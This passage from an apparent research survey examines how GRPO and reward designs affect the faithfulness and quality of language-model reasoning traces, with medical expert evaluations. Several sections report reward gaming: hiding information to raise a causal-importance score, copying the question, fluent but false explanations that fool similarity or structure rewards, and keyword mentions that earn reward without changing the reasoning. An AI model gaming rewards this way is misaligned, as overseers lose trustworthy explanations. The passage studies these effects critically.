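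A model could earn the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its trace, since the trace would then give the verifier the question. The researchers therefore also scored the traces with a stricter version of SR, which removes paraphrases of the question as well as the answer. The improvement remained, so copying doesn't explain all of it.

The printed examples are less reassuring. In one, the model trained with the sufficiency reward has to find the fewest swaps that make a string of ones and zeros alternate. It counts ten swaps for each of the two possible patterns, then gives the minimum as −1. The trace now contains concrete steps and a clear answer, but the answer doesn't follow from the steps.

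Yu and colleagues found a more serious problem with rewarding causal importance. A model can raise its CIR by leaving useful information out of the trace, so that the answer stays uncertain until the end. In their experiment with Gemma-3-4B, adding CIR to the ordinary reward shortened the average trace from 1,890 tokens to 316, cut the share of informative steps from 52% to 31%, and lowered accuracy on unfamiliar puzzles from 41.8% to 34.2%. The model also acknowledged hints only 10.7% of the time. The drop in accuracy contradicts the finding that the CIR reward preserves accuracy, although the two studies used different models and puzzles, and Yu and colleagues propose a competing reward.

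That competing reward is based on how much shuffling the steps of the trace lowers the answer's probability. It raised accuracy on the unfamiliar puzzles to 46.8% and acknowledgement of hints to 34.0%, but the model also followed misleading hints more often and declined unanswerable questions less often. Shuffling is also a weak test of whether the answer depends on the trace. He et al. found that shuffling the sentences of mathematical traces changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, even though the models needed those traces. A model can pick out the sentence that states the answer, wherever it is.

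### Whether changes of mind help

In some traces, the model seems to catch its own mistake. Guo and colleagues highlighted one in which R1-Zero broke off with "Wait" and started again, which they called an "aha moment". If such moments regularly corrected wrong answers, they would be evidence that the answer depends on the written reasoning.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for them in more than a million traces. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama models with GRPO on mathematics, and the smallest Qwen model also on cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. GPT-4o identified traces in which the model abandoned one approach for another. Only about 6.3% of traces contained such a change, and it did not become more common as training went on.

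Traces in which the model changed its approach were usually less accurate. For the smallest model, 2.6% of these traces ended in a correct answer, compared with 16.4% of the others. Most of the changes occurred on Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved, so this comparison exaggerates the difference, and the results for mathematics alone are more informative.

| Model | Correct with a change of approach (%) | Correct without one (%) |
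|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.4 | 32.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.2 | 66.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2 | 45.7 |

Part of this gap arises because models change approach more often on problems they find difficult. When the researchers compared attempts at the same problem, the smallest model's deficit shrank from 18 points to about 8. Even then, changing approach may not have caused the errors, because a model may do so when its attempt is already going badly.

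Having the smallest model answer each mathematics problem again, with an added instruction to reconsider, worked better and raised accuracy from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right ones to wrong. The gain was larger on problems where the model had been most uncertain the first time.

GRPO had improved these models by only 4 to 8 points in mathematics, so the study provides little evidence about training runs with much larger gains. The study also detected changes partly from words such as "wait", so it could have missed changes that the model did not state. In mathematics, though, traces in which these models said they were reconsidering were more likely than other traces to end in a wrong answer.

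## What experts conclude when they read the explanations

Textbook look-ups, planted hints and cut-off traces can reveal a step that is false or had no effect on the answer. They are less suited to catching a statement that is true in general but wrong for a particular patient. *Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from fertility treatment. Both partners carried a harmful variant of the same gene, so the plan included genetic testing of their embryos. DeepSeek-R1 generated three traces for this case, and two contained the argument that ordinary in vitro fertilisation (IVF) would be enough because the man's sperm were normal. But embryo testing requires ICSI, in which a single sperm is injected into the egg, to keep stray DNA out of the test.

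In that study, two fertility specialists scored traces for 200 cases on scales from 1 to 5. Their scores were 0.33 to 0.38 points higher for traces written with carefully chosen examples than for traces written without examples. GPT-4o, using the same criteria, gave nearly every trace a 4.

Expert readers can see differences that software misses. To isolate the effect of GRPO, two studies from 2026 showed experts explanations from a model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and from the same model after further training with GRPO. Fertility specialists leaned towards the SFT model, while radiologists leaned towards the GRPO model.

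### A fertility model rewarded for four decisions

*The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses 8,201 patient records from a hospital in Chengdu, China. The model, OpenBioLLM-8B, is a medical version of Llama 3. It reads a patient's age, hormone levels, ultrasound findings and history, writes out its reasoning, then makes five decisions: the type of infertility, an initial diagnosis, one of 11 treatments, one of 12 drug regimens for stimulating the ovaries, and a starting dose of the stimulating hormone.

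GPT-4o wrote the expert-style reasoning traces for SFT. It received each record with the doctor's actual decisions and explained those decisions, following six examples that two specialists had edited. The team cites its earlier study as validation of this approach, but the traces that the specialists rated in that study came from DeepSeek-R1.

GRPO started from the SFT model and rewarded four of the five decisions:

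$$r = 0.2\,r_{\text{type}}+0.3\,r_{\text{treatment}}+0.3\,r_{\text{regimen}}+0.2\,r_{\text{dose}}.$$

Doctors usually adjust the dose in steps of 25 international units (IU), so the dose reward allows for near misses:

$$r_{\text{dose}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the error is at most 25 IU}\\ 0.5 & \text{if it is more than 25 and at most 50 IU}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An output with the right type and treatment, the wrong regimen and a dose 50 IU too high scores 0.2 + 0.3 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.6, regardless of its reasoning. The initial diagnosis adds nothing to the score because it is free text that a program can't easily match. The team collected 1,678 examples for this stage, mostly from cases or categories that the SFT model had got wrong, and trained on 90% of them. The model was best after a single pass through the data.

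The table shows the results for 821 patients whose records played no part in training. The average covers type, treatment and regimen.

| Decision | SFT | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Type of infertility (%) | 92.57 | 92.57 |
| Treatment (%) | 73.81 | 76.49 |
| Drug regimen (%) | 63.70 | 62.36 |
| Average (%) | 76.69 | 77.14 |
| Initial diagnosis, complete match (%) | 16.08 | 20.32 |
| Average dose error (IU) | 43.88 | 44.94 |

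GRPO raised the average by 0.45 points, which is 11 more correct decisions in a test of 2,463. There were 22 more correct treatments and 11 fewer correct regimens. The regimen and the dose both got slightly worse even though the reward covered them. The initial diagnosis improved by 4 points according to an LLM judge, although it was not part of the reward.

### What the two specialists preferred

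Two specialists in reproductive medicine, who both co-wrote the paper, read the two models' outputs for 100 patients without knowing which model wrote each one. They scored each output from 1 to 5 on three qualities. They also flagged any output whose reasoning contained wrong or irrelevant information, which the paper calls hallucination.

The P value in the table is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the specialists really rated the two models alike. Researchers usually look for a value below .05. Liu and colleagues adjusted the values upwards because making three comparisons increases the probability that at least one will produce a low value by chance.

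| | SFT | SFT, then GRPO | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 4.04 | 3.99 | .21 |
| Reasoning | 4.17 | 4.08 | .07 |
| Feasibility of the treatment plan | 4.21 | 4.09 | .06 |
| Outputs flagged for hallucination (%) | 18.5 | 15 | not reported |

These differences are small. With 200 reasoning scores per model, a gap of 0.09 means the SFT model would have tied if 18 of its scores had been one point lower. The team's earlier study found gaps between prompting methods that were roughly three to four times as large. The statistics are also fragile. A preprint with the same title, by Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), reported the same average scores with adjusted P values of .048 and .045, and called both differences significant.

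The GRPO model, however, received slightly fewer flags for hallucination. Most of the 67 flags across both models were for harmless inventions, such as a breast cyst that the patient did not have, but the specialists considered 10 of them potentially unsafe. The paper doesn't break down those 10 by model.

The SFT model did much better when the specialists picked the best of three responses, one from each model and one from the patient's chart. The chart response was the plan recorded there, with reasoning that GPT-4o had drafted and specialists had edited. The specialists chose the SFT model's response 51.2% of the time, the GRPO model's 26.2% and the chart's 22.6%. When votes for the chart are excluded, the SFT model received 66.2% of the remaining votes, which would rarely happen by chance (adjusted P below .001).

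But one of the two specialists behind that figure chose SFT over GRPO 77.5% of the time, and the other did so 54% of the time. A fair coin tossed 100 times splits at least as unevenly as 54 to 46 about half the time, so the second specialist may have had no preference.

### How much the raters agreed

Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed rate of agreement $p_o$ with the rate $p_e$ expected by chance:

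$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Weighted kappa, which counts close ratings as partial agreement, was 0.05 for the fertility specialists.

Liu and colleagues point out that kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all scores are alike, as they were here (62.3% were 4s, 23.8% were 5s and 13.8% were 3s). They also report several other measures of agreement. By one of these, the specialists' scores were within one point of each other 93.7% of the time.

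Scores drawn at random in the same proportions would be within one point of each other just as often. Because there are almost no 1s or 2s, two scores that differ by more than one point are almost always a 3 and a 5. The probability of that pair is 2 × 0.138 × 0.238, or about 6.6%, so random scores would be within one point about 93.4% of the time. The specialists gave identical scores 41% of the time, compared with about 46% for random scores.

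The paper also reports a kappa of 0.26, adjusted for lopsided scores. This adjustment assumes that all five scores are equally likely, so two specialists would agree by chance one time in five. Counting only the three scores the specialists used would lower the kappa to about 0.12.

Raters can have a real overall preference even when their agreement on individual cases is low. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), clinicians compared two methods of explaining a model's predictions. Their majority vote on the quality of the concepts favoured one method in 39 of 50 pairs and the other in 4, yet kappa was 0.04. When nearly every rater leans the same way, chance produces a lot of agreement, and the few disagreements can occur on any pair. A shared preference would also make a low kappa much less worrying in the fertility study, but only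 one of its two raters clearly had a preference.

### Is there an "alignment paradox"?

Liu and colleagues call it an "alignment paradox" when training makes a model measurably more accurate but doctors find its reasoning and plans worse. They call their own evidence exploratory.

The results give little support to the first half of the paradox. Of the rewarded decisions, only the treatment decision improved, and its P value rose from .02 to .12 after correction for multiple comparisons. The second half rests on rating differences that narrowly miss significance and on a preference that came mostly from one person.

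As further support, the paper cites a fall in accuracy on patients who needed ICSI. This is itself a loss of accuracy, so it can't show that accuracy and quality diverge, but it does suggest where the gain in treatment decisions came from. After GRPO, the model chose correctly for 443 of 483 standard IVF patients, up from 418, but for only 52 of 96 standard ICSI patients, down from 61. The model had shifted towards the most common treatment, which increases the total reward when every patient counts equally. A specialist might reasonably find the resulting plans less tailored to the patient. Liu and colleagues suggest that accuracy on ICSI also fell partly because sperm test results, a main reason for choosing ICSI, appeared only in the free-text notes.

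An answer counts as correct in this task if it matches the plan in the patient's chart, but a match seemed to make little difference to the specialists' ratings. They gave the SFT model's plans an average feasibility score of 4.23 when the dose matched the chart exactly and 4.19 when it did not. For the GRPO model, the scores were 4.07 and 4.10. In the three-way choice, they picked the chart's plan least often. Many patients probably have more than one acceptable plan, so a reward for matching the chart may push the model towards one hospital's habits without making specialists judge its plans to be better.

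The simplest explanation of these results is that a short GRPO run changed the model only a little, and one of the two readers preferred the explanations it wrote before the run. There may still be a real trade-off between accuracy and explanation quality, but detecting one of this size would take more raters, preferably from other hospitals.

### Radiologists and the X-ray reports

In *Reinforcement Learning Improves LLM Accuracy and Reasoning in Disease Classification from Radiology Reports*, Wei, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave their models an easier task. The model reads a written report of a chest X-ray and lists which of 13 findings it describes, such as pneumonia or fluid around the lungs. To explain its answer, the model mostly has to point to the right phrase. In the prompt's example, the explanation for "support devices" is that the report mentions a breathing tube, a feeding tube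 and a line into a vein.

The team trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-3B and a small Phi-3 model on 2,000 reports that GPT-4o had labelled. The SFT texts contained the list of findings and nothing at all between the reasoning tags. GRPO then used the same reports with this reward:

$$r = 0.8\,r_{\text{accuracy}}+0.2\,r_{\text{format}}.$$

The accuracy part of the reward was the average of precision (the share of listed findings that were correct) and recall (the share of correct findings that the model listed). To earn format points, an output had to include reasoning that did more than repeat the list, but the reasoning did not have to be good.

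The table gives results on 100 hand-labelled reports. Reasoning recall here is the share of the correct findings that the explanation mentions, as counted by GPT-4o. This is looser than the reasoning recall used with the case reports, which was based on doctors' actual reasons.

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 after SFT (%) | 64 | 78 | 63 |
| F1 after SFT and GRPO (%) | 73 | 83 | 71 |
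| Reasoning recall, untrained (%) | 43.5 | 17.1 | 40.0 |
| Reasoning recall after SFT (%) | 45.6 | 0 | 71.5 |
| Reasoning recall after SFT and GRPO (%) | 72.5 | 64.7 | 71.4 |

Wei and colleagues also tested each model on two other sets of reports, making nine combinations of model and report set. GRPO raised F1 in eight of them and reasoning recall in eight. Part of the rise in reasoning recall comes from the better answers, since a model that identifies more findings has more of them to mention.

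Two radiologists, again both authors, then compared explanations for 50 of the reports, with the two models' outputs in random order. One preferred the GRPO model's explanation in 30 cases and the SFT model's in 17, with 3 ties. The other preferred GRPO in 18 and SFT in 11, with 21 ties. Neither result is conclusive, because coin tosses would give splits at least this uneven about 8% and 26% of the time, respectively. In the 29 cases where both radiologists had a preference, they agreed on 20, somewhat more than the 15 or 16 expected by chance.

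It is less clear what the radiologists were judging. They were asked to pick the explanation more consistent with the report and with the correct list of findings. GRPO had made the models' lists more accurate, so an explanation could be chosen because it supported a better list, even if its reasoning was no better. For each report, the trained model also produced five outputs, and the original, untrained model summarised their reasoning into one final explanation. The radiologists probably read these summaries, so they were partly comparing texts written by the same untrained model.

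### What SFT had taught each model

The most obvious difference between the two studies is the text used for SFT. The fertility model was trained on thousands of full explanations, while the radiology models were trained to leave the reasoning section blank.

After SFT, Llama returned bare lists and its reasoning recall was zero. GRPO rewarded any non-empty explanation, and reasoning recall rose to 64.7%, well above the untrained model's 17.1%. The fertility model had much less room to improve. The specialists already rated its reasoning at 4.17 out of 5 after SFT, and the reward gave no credit for maintaining that quality. The only direct restraint was a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, a fortieth of the weight in *DeepSeekMath*. From that starting point, GRPO was more likely to leave the explanations unchanged or make them worse than to improve them much.

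This is a plausible explanation for the opposite results, but the radiology data support it only in part. For Qwen and Phi-3, SFT on blank reasoning raised reasoning recall on all three sets of reports, perhaps because the test prompt asked for reasoning and included an example. By this measure, GRPO had no lost reasoning to restore in those models. The radiologists were probably reading explanations from one of them. The paper doesn't name the model, but Llama's explanations after SFT would have been empty, and empty explanations are unlikely to have won 17 of 50 comparisons.

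GRPO's effect on accuracy may matter as much. GRPO clearly improved the lists of findings, and the radiologists could see the correct lists. It barely changed the fertility model's decisions, and the specialists' ratings depended little on whether those decisions matched the chart.

Wei and colleagues also tried continuing SFT in place of GRPO, using 200 reports for which GPT-4o had written the reasoning. For all three models, reasoning recall on the 100 hand-labelled reports was slightly higher than after GRPO on 2,000 reports, reaching 74.6% to 76.3%, but F1 was 2 to 8 points lower. The team did not run GRPO on the models trained on these explanations, which would have tested whether it weakens reasoning that SFT has taught.

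### Other expert comparisons

Even in medicine, few studies isolate the effect of GRPO on expert judgments. The cardiologists who read ECG-R1's explanations and the specialist who sorted the gene-editing ones saw only the trained systems' output. Panels are also usually small, and *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) notes that they often come from a single institution or specialty. It pools scores from 160 clinicians in seven studies of medical AI, an average of about 23 per study, while the fertility and radiology studies had two each.

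Even when the source of a text is hidden, readers may be influenced by who they think wrote it. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), physicians read diagnostic discussions by a doctor and by an AI system and guessed which was which. They were right in 16 of 62 trials. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so they seem to have noticed a difference in style but matched the styles to the wrong sources. Neither the fertility paper nor the radiology paper reports testing whether readers could identify the source.

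*MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) avoided one problem in the radiology study by using only cases that both models had diagnosed correctly. The team turned clinical guidelines into small programs that take a patient's details and return a recommendation. A language model wrote traces that followed each program's steps, and the team trained Qwen3.5-9B on them with SFT, then used GRPO with rewards for format and correct answers. Two physicians compared its explanations with GPT-5.0's on 30 cases, without knowing which model wrote each one. The table shows how often they preferred the trained model, excluding ties.

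| Quality | Preferred the trained model (%) |
|---|---|
| Completeness | 92 |
| Faithfulness to the evidence in the case | 85 |
| Validity of the reasoning | 79 |
| Clarity | 52 |

The even result for clarity suggests that the physicians weren't simply choosing the smoother text. But they saw no explanations from the model before GRPO, and the guideline traces could account for the whole advantage.

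Chest X-ray specialists also strongly preferred a trained model's reasoning in *Toward Clinically Explainable AI for Medical Diagnosis* (Zhu, Pu and colleagues, 2025). The model, DeepMedix-R1, takes the X-ray images as input. It started as Qwen2.5-VL-7B and was trained with SFT, a cold start on 3,900 traces written by GPT-4.1, and GRPO with a small bonus for citing the coordinates of image regions. Four physicians compared its reasoning with the untrained model's on 210 examples and preferred it 74% of the time. But when they judged the steps individually, they rated 75.0% of the trained model's steps correct, compared with 75.3% of the untrained model's. They may have preferred the trained model's explanations because they were more detailed or looked more professional, both of which the preference questions asked about.

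## Rewards that score the explanation itself

Developers can reward the explanation itself as well as the answer and the format. The rewards for causal importance and sufficiency do this, but they measure how the answer relates to the trace rather than the quality of the trace. To reward quality more directly, developers need a substitute for an answer key, such as similarity to an expert's text, a second model's rating, or the share of steps that a source supports.

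Training with GRPO usually raises the score used as the reward, so a higher score alone is weak evidence of better explanations. A measure that was not part of the reward also has to improve, preferably compared with a model trained only on correctness and format. Few of the studies below meet both conditions.

### Closeness to a tutor's explanation

In *Shaping Explanations*, Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025) trained a model on multiple-choice questions from Italy's entrance exam for medical schools, which covers biology, chemistry, physics, mathematics and logic. The questions were from 2011 to 2024, and each had a step-by-step explanation by a tutor. They took an Italian version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, trained it further on textbooks, and ran SFT on the questions and explanations. They then used GRPO with a four-part reward: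 a correct answer, the required tags, a non-empty reasoning block, and similarity between the model's explanation and the tutor's.

To measure similarity, a small model with 600 million parameters turns each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. But explanations of exam questions all resemble each other somewhat, so even an irrelevant one gets a high value. Pappone and colleagues therefore subtract the similarity to an average explanation, $v_{\text{avg}}$, and multiply the result by 4 to spread it between 0 and 1:

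$$r_{\text{sim}}=4\big[\cos(v_{\text{model}},v_{\text{tutor}})-\cos(v_{\text{model}},v_{\text{avg}})\big].$$

An explanation with a similarity of 0.85 to the tutor's and 0.65 to the average receives a reward of 0.8, while a generic explanation with a similarity of 0.7 to both receives a reward of 0.

The team also tried replacing this part of the reward with an LLM judge's score or with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. Three language models compared pairs of explanations from different versions, without being told which version wrote each one. The table gives the results as Elo ratings, where a larger gap means that the higher-rated version wins more often.

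| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1467 |
| Textbooks | 1504 |
| Textbooks, then SFT | 1485 |
| GRPO with an LLM judge's score | 1481 |
| GRPO with word overlap | 1507 |
| GRPO with embedding similarity and word overlap | 1542 |
| GRPO with embedding similarity | 1554 |

The embedding-trained model's 88-point lead over the baseline means that the judges would prefer its explanation about 62% of the time. Accuracy was 58% with each of the three explanation rewards used alone, compared with 46.5% for the baseline. The choice of explanation reward therefore affected which explanations the judges preferred, but not how often the model was right.

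The judges assessed logical soundness, clarity, completeness and focus without using the tutors' texts as their standard, so the improvement is not just a rise in the rewarded score. But the judges were all language models, and no tutor or student took part. Pappone and colleagues also report no GRPO run with only the correctness and format rewards. The word-overlap run is a partial substitute, because its other rewards were the same and it still finished 47 points behind.

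A model could exploit this reward by writing an explanation that is on the right topic and sounds like a tutor but gets a detail wrong. An embedding summarises a whole text, so one false sentence may hardly change it. An explanation that names Wernicke's encephalopathy and then falsely claims that thiamine speeds up the breakdown of alcohol might score nearly as well as a correct one. Adding errors to copies of the tutors' explanations and scoring them would show how serious this weakness is.

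### Matching an expert's steps

A single score for a whole explanation doesn't tell the model which part to change. In *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), the model instead has to predict an expert's solution one step at a time. It receives the problem and the expert's steps so far, reasons in its own words, and then writes the next step. The reward compares only that step with the expert's:

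$$R=\frac{2M}{T},$$

where $M$ is the number of elements in matching stretches of the two steps and $T$ is their combined length. An output in the wrong format gets −1. Nothing scores the reasoning that the model writes before the step, and nothing checks the final answer.

Suppose the elements are words and the expert's step is "The missing vitamin is thiamine". If the model writes "The missing vitamin is folate", four of the five words match and the reward is 8/10, or 0.8. If it writes "He lacks thiamine", only one word matches and the reward is 2/8, or 0.25. The false step gets more than three times the reward of the true one. Over many examples, getting the step right still increases the reward, because the right words match more often than the wrong ones, but copying the expert's phrasing increases it too.

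The experts here were models. Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to 1,000 hard problems, mostly in mathematics. The table gives the trained model's average over seven scores from four mathematics tests.

| Training | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| SFT on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 16.6 |
| GRPO, correct answer | 24.5 |
| GRPO, similarity to the whole solution | 25.9 |
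| GRPO, similarity step by step | 27.6 |
| GRPO, step by step, then correct answer | 28.3 |

(The seven scores printed for step-by-step training average 26.9, not 27.6.)

The correctness reward had little effect because the model solved so few of these problems. A similarity reward can still distinguish between attempts when all of them fail. However, the gain over no training is only 2 or 3 points, and it depends on discarding groups of outputs with nearly equal rewards. Without that filter, step-by-step training averaged 24.7%.

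The gains were larger in software engineering, where a step is a command such as a file search. A 7-billion-parameter coding model fixed 14.8% of real software bugs when told which files to edit, up from 5.8% before training. Another team's SFT model fixed 8.4%. The two models did not learn from the same examples, because the SFT model predates Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which supplied the expert steps for this experiment.

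Accuracy was the main measure in both experiments. Deng and colleagues give examples in which the model plans, adjusts and checks its work partway through a solution, but examples can't show whether its reasoning became sounder overall.

### Learning the reward from examples

Developers can train a second model, called a critic, to recognise expert work, then use its score as the reward instead of writing a formula for similarity. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would favour given examples of good behaviour. Developers usually alternate between training the critic and training the main model, so the critic has to keep finding new differences between the main model's outputs and the expert's.

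A critic trained on expert traces labelled "good" and the model's own traces labelled "bad" could learn to judge style, because style is the easiest way to tell the two apart. A biologist on a forum might write "I know from the Xenopus field", and an untrained model rarely would. The critic could reward such phrases without checking any biology, and the model could learn to use them. The labels would also be wrong whenever the model reasoned well.

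Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, change the labels in two ways, so that style alone no longer separates good traces from bad ones. They label a trace from the model good if it reaches the same answer as the expert's, so the model's style appears under both labels. They also damage copies of the expert traces and label them bad, so the expert's style appears under both labels too. For school arithmetic, software changes a number, swaps two numbers or flips a plus or minus sign. For medical questions, ChatGPT writes a plausible argument for each wrong option.

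The critic gives each token a probability $D$ of belonging to a good trace, and the reward is the log-odds:

$$v=\log D-\log(1-D).$$

A probability of 0.9 gives a reward of about 2.2, 0.5 gives 0, and 0.2 gives about −1.4.

The next table shows how the labels affected a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on school arithmetic. The critic's AUC measures how well the critic ranks correct traces above incorrect ones.

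| Training data for the critic | Model's accuracy (%) | Critic's AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels not based on the answer | 31 | 62 |
| Labels based on agreement with the expert's answer | 56 | 77 |
| Agreement, with changed numbers | 58 | 78 |
| Agreement, with swapped numbers | 56 | 84 |
| Agreement, with changed operators | 56 | 85 |

Nearly all of the model's improvement came from checking the answer. The damaged traces mainly made the critic better at ranking finished outputs, but also reduced its reliance on style. With all the changes, the correlation between the critic's reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.54, and the correlation between its reward and layout fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

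Comparing the model's answer with the expert's is much like checking it with a correctness reward, although Fanconi and colleagues present the method as one for tasks without a program to verify answers. GRPO with a correctness reward is therefore the more relevant comparison, and this table shows it for medical exam questions. The critic here scored only the end of each trace, which was usually the most stable setting.

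| Training (accuracy, %) | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the traces | 65.4 | 79.5 | 67.4 |
| GRPO, learned reward | 67.1 | 77.6 | 68.9 |
| GRPO, correct answer | 69.2 | 82.8 | 71.8 |

The plain correctness reward gave the highest accuracy here and in all six comparisons on arithmetic and general science. Scoring every token sometimes greatly reduced accuracy. On school arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B reached 38.4% when the critic scored every token and 85.8% when it scored only the end. In some runs, the critic's learned reward rose but accuracy did not.

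The critic may be more useful for finding mistakes. Fanconi and colleagues planted one error in each of a set of correct arithmetic traces and looked for the sharpest drop in the token-by-token reward. The drop was within one token of the error in 48% to 66% of cases, compared with about 12% by chance. However, the planted errors were changed numbers and operators, the same kinds the critic had seen in training. This precision also adds little to GRPO training, because the software averages the token rewards and gives every token in an output the same advantage. Fanconi and colleagues measured the trained models by accuracy, so their results don't show whether the models' explanations contained fewer errors.

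*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) has a critic compare an expert's answer with the model's answer to the same question. The critic labels one as the expert's or declares a tie. It earns a point for identifying the expert's answer, and the model earns a point when the critic mistakes the model's answer for the expert's. The same language model serves as both critic and answerer.

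The model and the critic also earn a partial reward for a tie. Without it, once the model's answers were as good as the expert's, the critic could only guess, and the resulting random rewards would harm the model's training. If a tie earns the critic 0.55, it does better by declaring one than by guessing, which earns 0.5 on average. A small Qwen model scored 41.3% on a mathematics test with the tie option and 38.6% without it.

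On the same test, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with this method reached 57.5%, above SFT (42.3%) but below GRPO with a correctness reward (66.2%). The method is meant for tasks that have no such reward, so Cai and colleagues also tested it on poetry. GPT-5 preferred the trained model's poem to the expert's in 25.0% of comparisons, compared with 5.9% for SFT.

The critic receives only the final answers, so it constrains the reasoning before them no more than an ordinary correctness reward does. A developer could have the critic compare the explanations too, but it might then learn to recognise the expert's style again.

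### The form of an argument

An explanation can also earn points for its structure, which needs no expert text. Kim and Yang (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a small classifier to label each sentence of a trace with the parts it plays in an argument. The labels come mostly from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument. They include claim, evidence, backing (support such as a definition or theorem), qualifier (an expression of doubt or certainty) and monitoring (the model checking itself). The score is

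$$\text{TRACE}=0.7\,V+0.3\,C,\qquad C=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{N_{\text{good}}-N_{\text{bad}}}{N_{\text{total}}}+1\right).$$

$V$ is the average match between each sentence's labels and a list of approved labels and combinations. $C$ depends on the transitions between sentences. For example, moving from evidence to a claim is good, and moving from one expression of doubt to another is bad.

A trace for the thiamine question might read, "The man depends on alcohol. So he needs thiamine. Thiamine speeds up the breakdown of alcohol in the blood." If the classifier labels these sentences as evidence, claim and backing, every sentence has an approved label and both transitions are good, so $V$ and $C$ are both 1. The trace gets a perfect score even though its third sentence is false. A more cautious trace can score lower, because a sentence labelled as both a claim and a qualifier counts as only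 half a match.

Kim and Yang acknowledge that the TRACE score measures structure, not factual correctness. They used it to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school arithmetic. A correct answer earned 2 points, the TRACE score added up to 1, and length added up to almost 1. Five sentences earned half a point for length, and 30 earned about 0.9.

| Training | School arithmetic (%) | Science questions (%) |
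|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8 | 55.8 |
| GRPO, correct answer and length | 77.9 | 57.9 |
| GRPO, correct answer, length and TRACE | 84.7 | 59.9 |

The last two rows differ only in the TRACE score, so they are good evidence that rewarding structure can help accuracy, at least for a small model on arithmetic. They are weaker evidence that the explanations improved, because the experiment measured accuracy, and Kim and Yang had chosen which transitions count as good or bad by finding the sets that best predicted benchmark accuracy. The model may simply have learned habits that go with correct answers.

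In early runs that rewarded only the TRACE structure score, outputs shrank to one claim and a little evidence, with no expressions of doubt. When a length reward was added, the model wrote well-structured arguments that had nothing to do with the facts of the problem. Adding the correctness reward reduced both effects.

*ReFIne* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach to layout. It trained Qwen3 models to restate the problem, list the facts, make a plan, reason, answer, and assess their own work with a confidence score from 0 to 10. Training began with SFT on about 8,000 such traces, followed by GRPO with a reward that weighted four things equally: a correct answer, all the section tags in order, references to earlier sections, and a confidence score that matches whether the answer is correct. The confidence reward uses the squared-error rule, so its expected value is highest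 when the stated confidence equals the probability of being correct.

A model earns a third of the reward for references for each of the words "understanding", "facts" and "plan" that appears in its reasoning section. The sentence "From my understanding of the facts, I will follow the plan" would earn the full reward.

GRPO greatly increased these mentions, but other measurements suggest that the reasoning itself changed less. The table shows the smallest model's results on the 2024 AIME. An LLM judge decided whether the reasoning kept to what each section contained.

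| Section | Mentioned: SFT → SFT and GRPO (%) | Followed: SFT → SFT and GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 7 → 94 | 98 → 98 |
| Facts | 16 → 86 | 99 → 99 |
| Plan | 32 → 82 | 95 → 94 |

According to the judge, the model already followed its own facts and plan after SFT, though it seldom mentioned them. GRPO taught it to name those sections, which may help readers navigate a long trace but did not make the model follow its plan more closely.

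Sun and colleagues did use measures other than the reward. They compared their sectioned models with "plain" ones, trained with SFT on ordinary reasoning traces and GRPO with only a correctness reward. An LLM judge usually found the sectioned traces easier to read. When a planted hint from a professor turned a wrong answer into a right one, the sectioned models acknowledged the hint more often than the plain ones in all 12 combinations of model and test. On school arithmetic, the sectioned 4-billion-parameter model acknowledged it 98% of the time and the plain one 72%. They report similar accuracy for both kinds of model.

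The sectioned format probably explains part of the result for hints, because a model that has to list every fact in the prompt will often list the hint too. The sectioned and plain models differ in both their SFT texts and their rewards, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from GRPO.

### Steps that a source supports

Some questions come with the text needed to answer them, such as a patient's notes or a contract. A second model can then check each step of the explanation against that text. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) counts a step as supported if everything in it appears in the text or follows logically from it. The paper calls this "context faithfulness", which is different from whether a trace reflects what produced the answer. In one of its examples, a model's step says that every advance in genetic research raises ethical dilemmas, which is unsupported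 because the passage says that almost all do.

A true fact also counts against the model if it comes from outside the text. One model wrote correctly that Bromma is a district of Stockholm, but the step counted against it because the passages didn't mention this. This strictness works for a summary of a contract but less well for a medical explanation, because a doctor has to combine the patient's notes with knowledge that the notes don't contain.

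Pham and colleagues had human annotators label the steps of 437 difficult traces. Among the traces with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still reached the correct answer, so a correctness reward could reinforce those steps. The traces were chosen because LLM judges disagreed about them, so this figure isn't an estimate for ordinary outputs.

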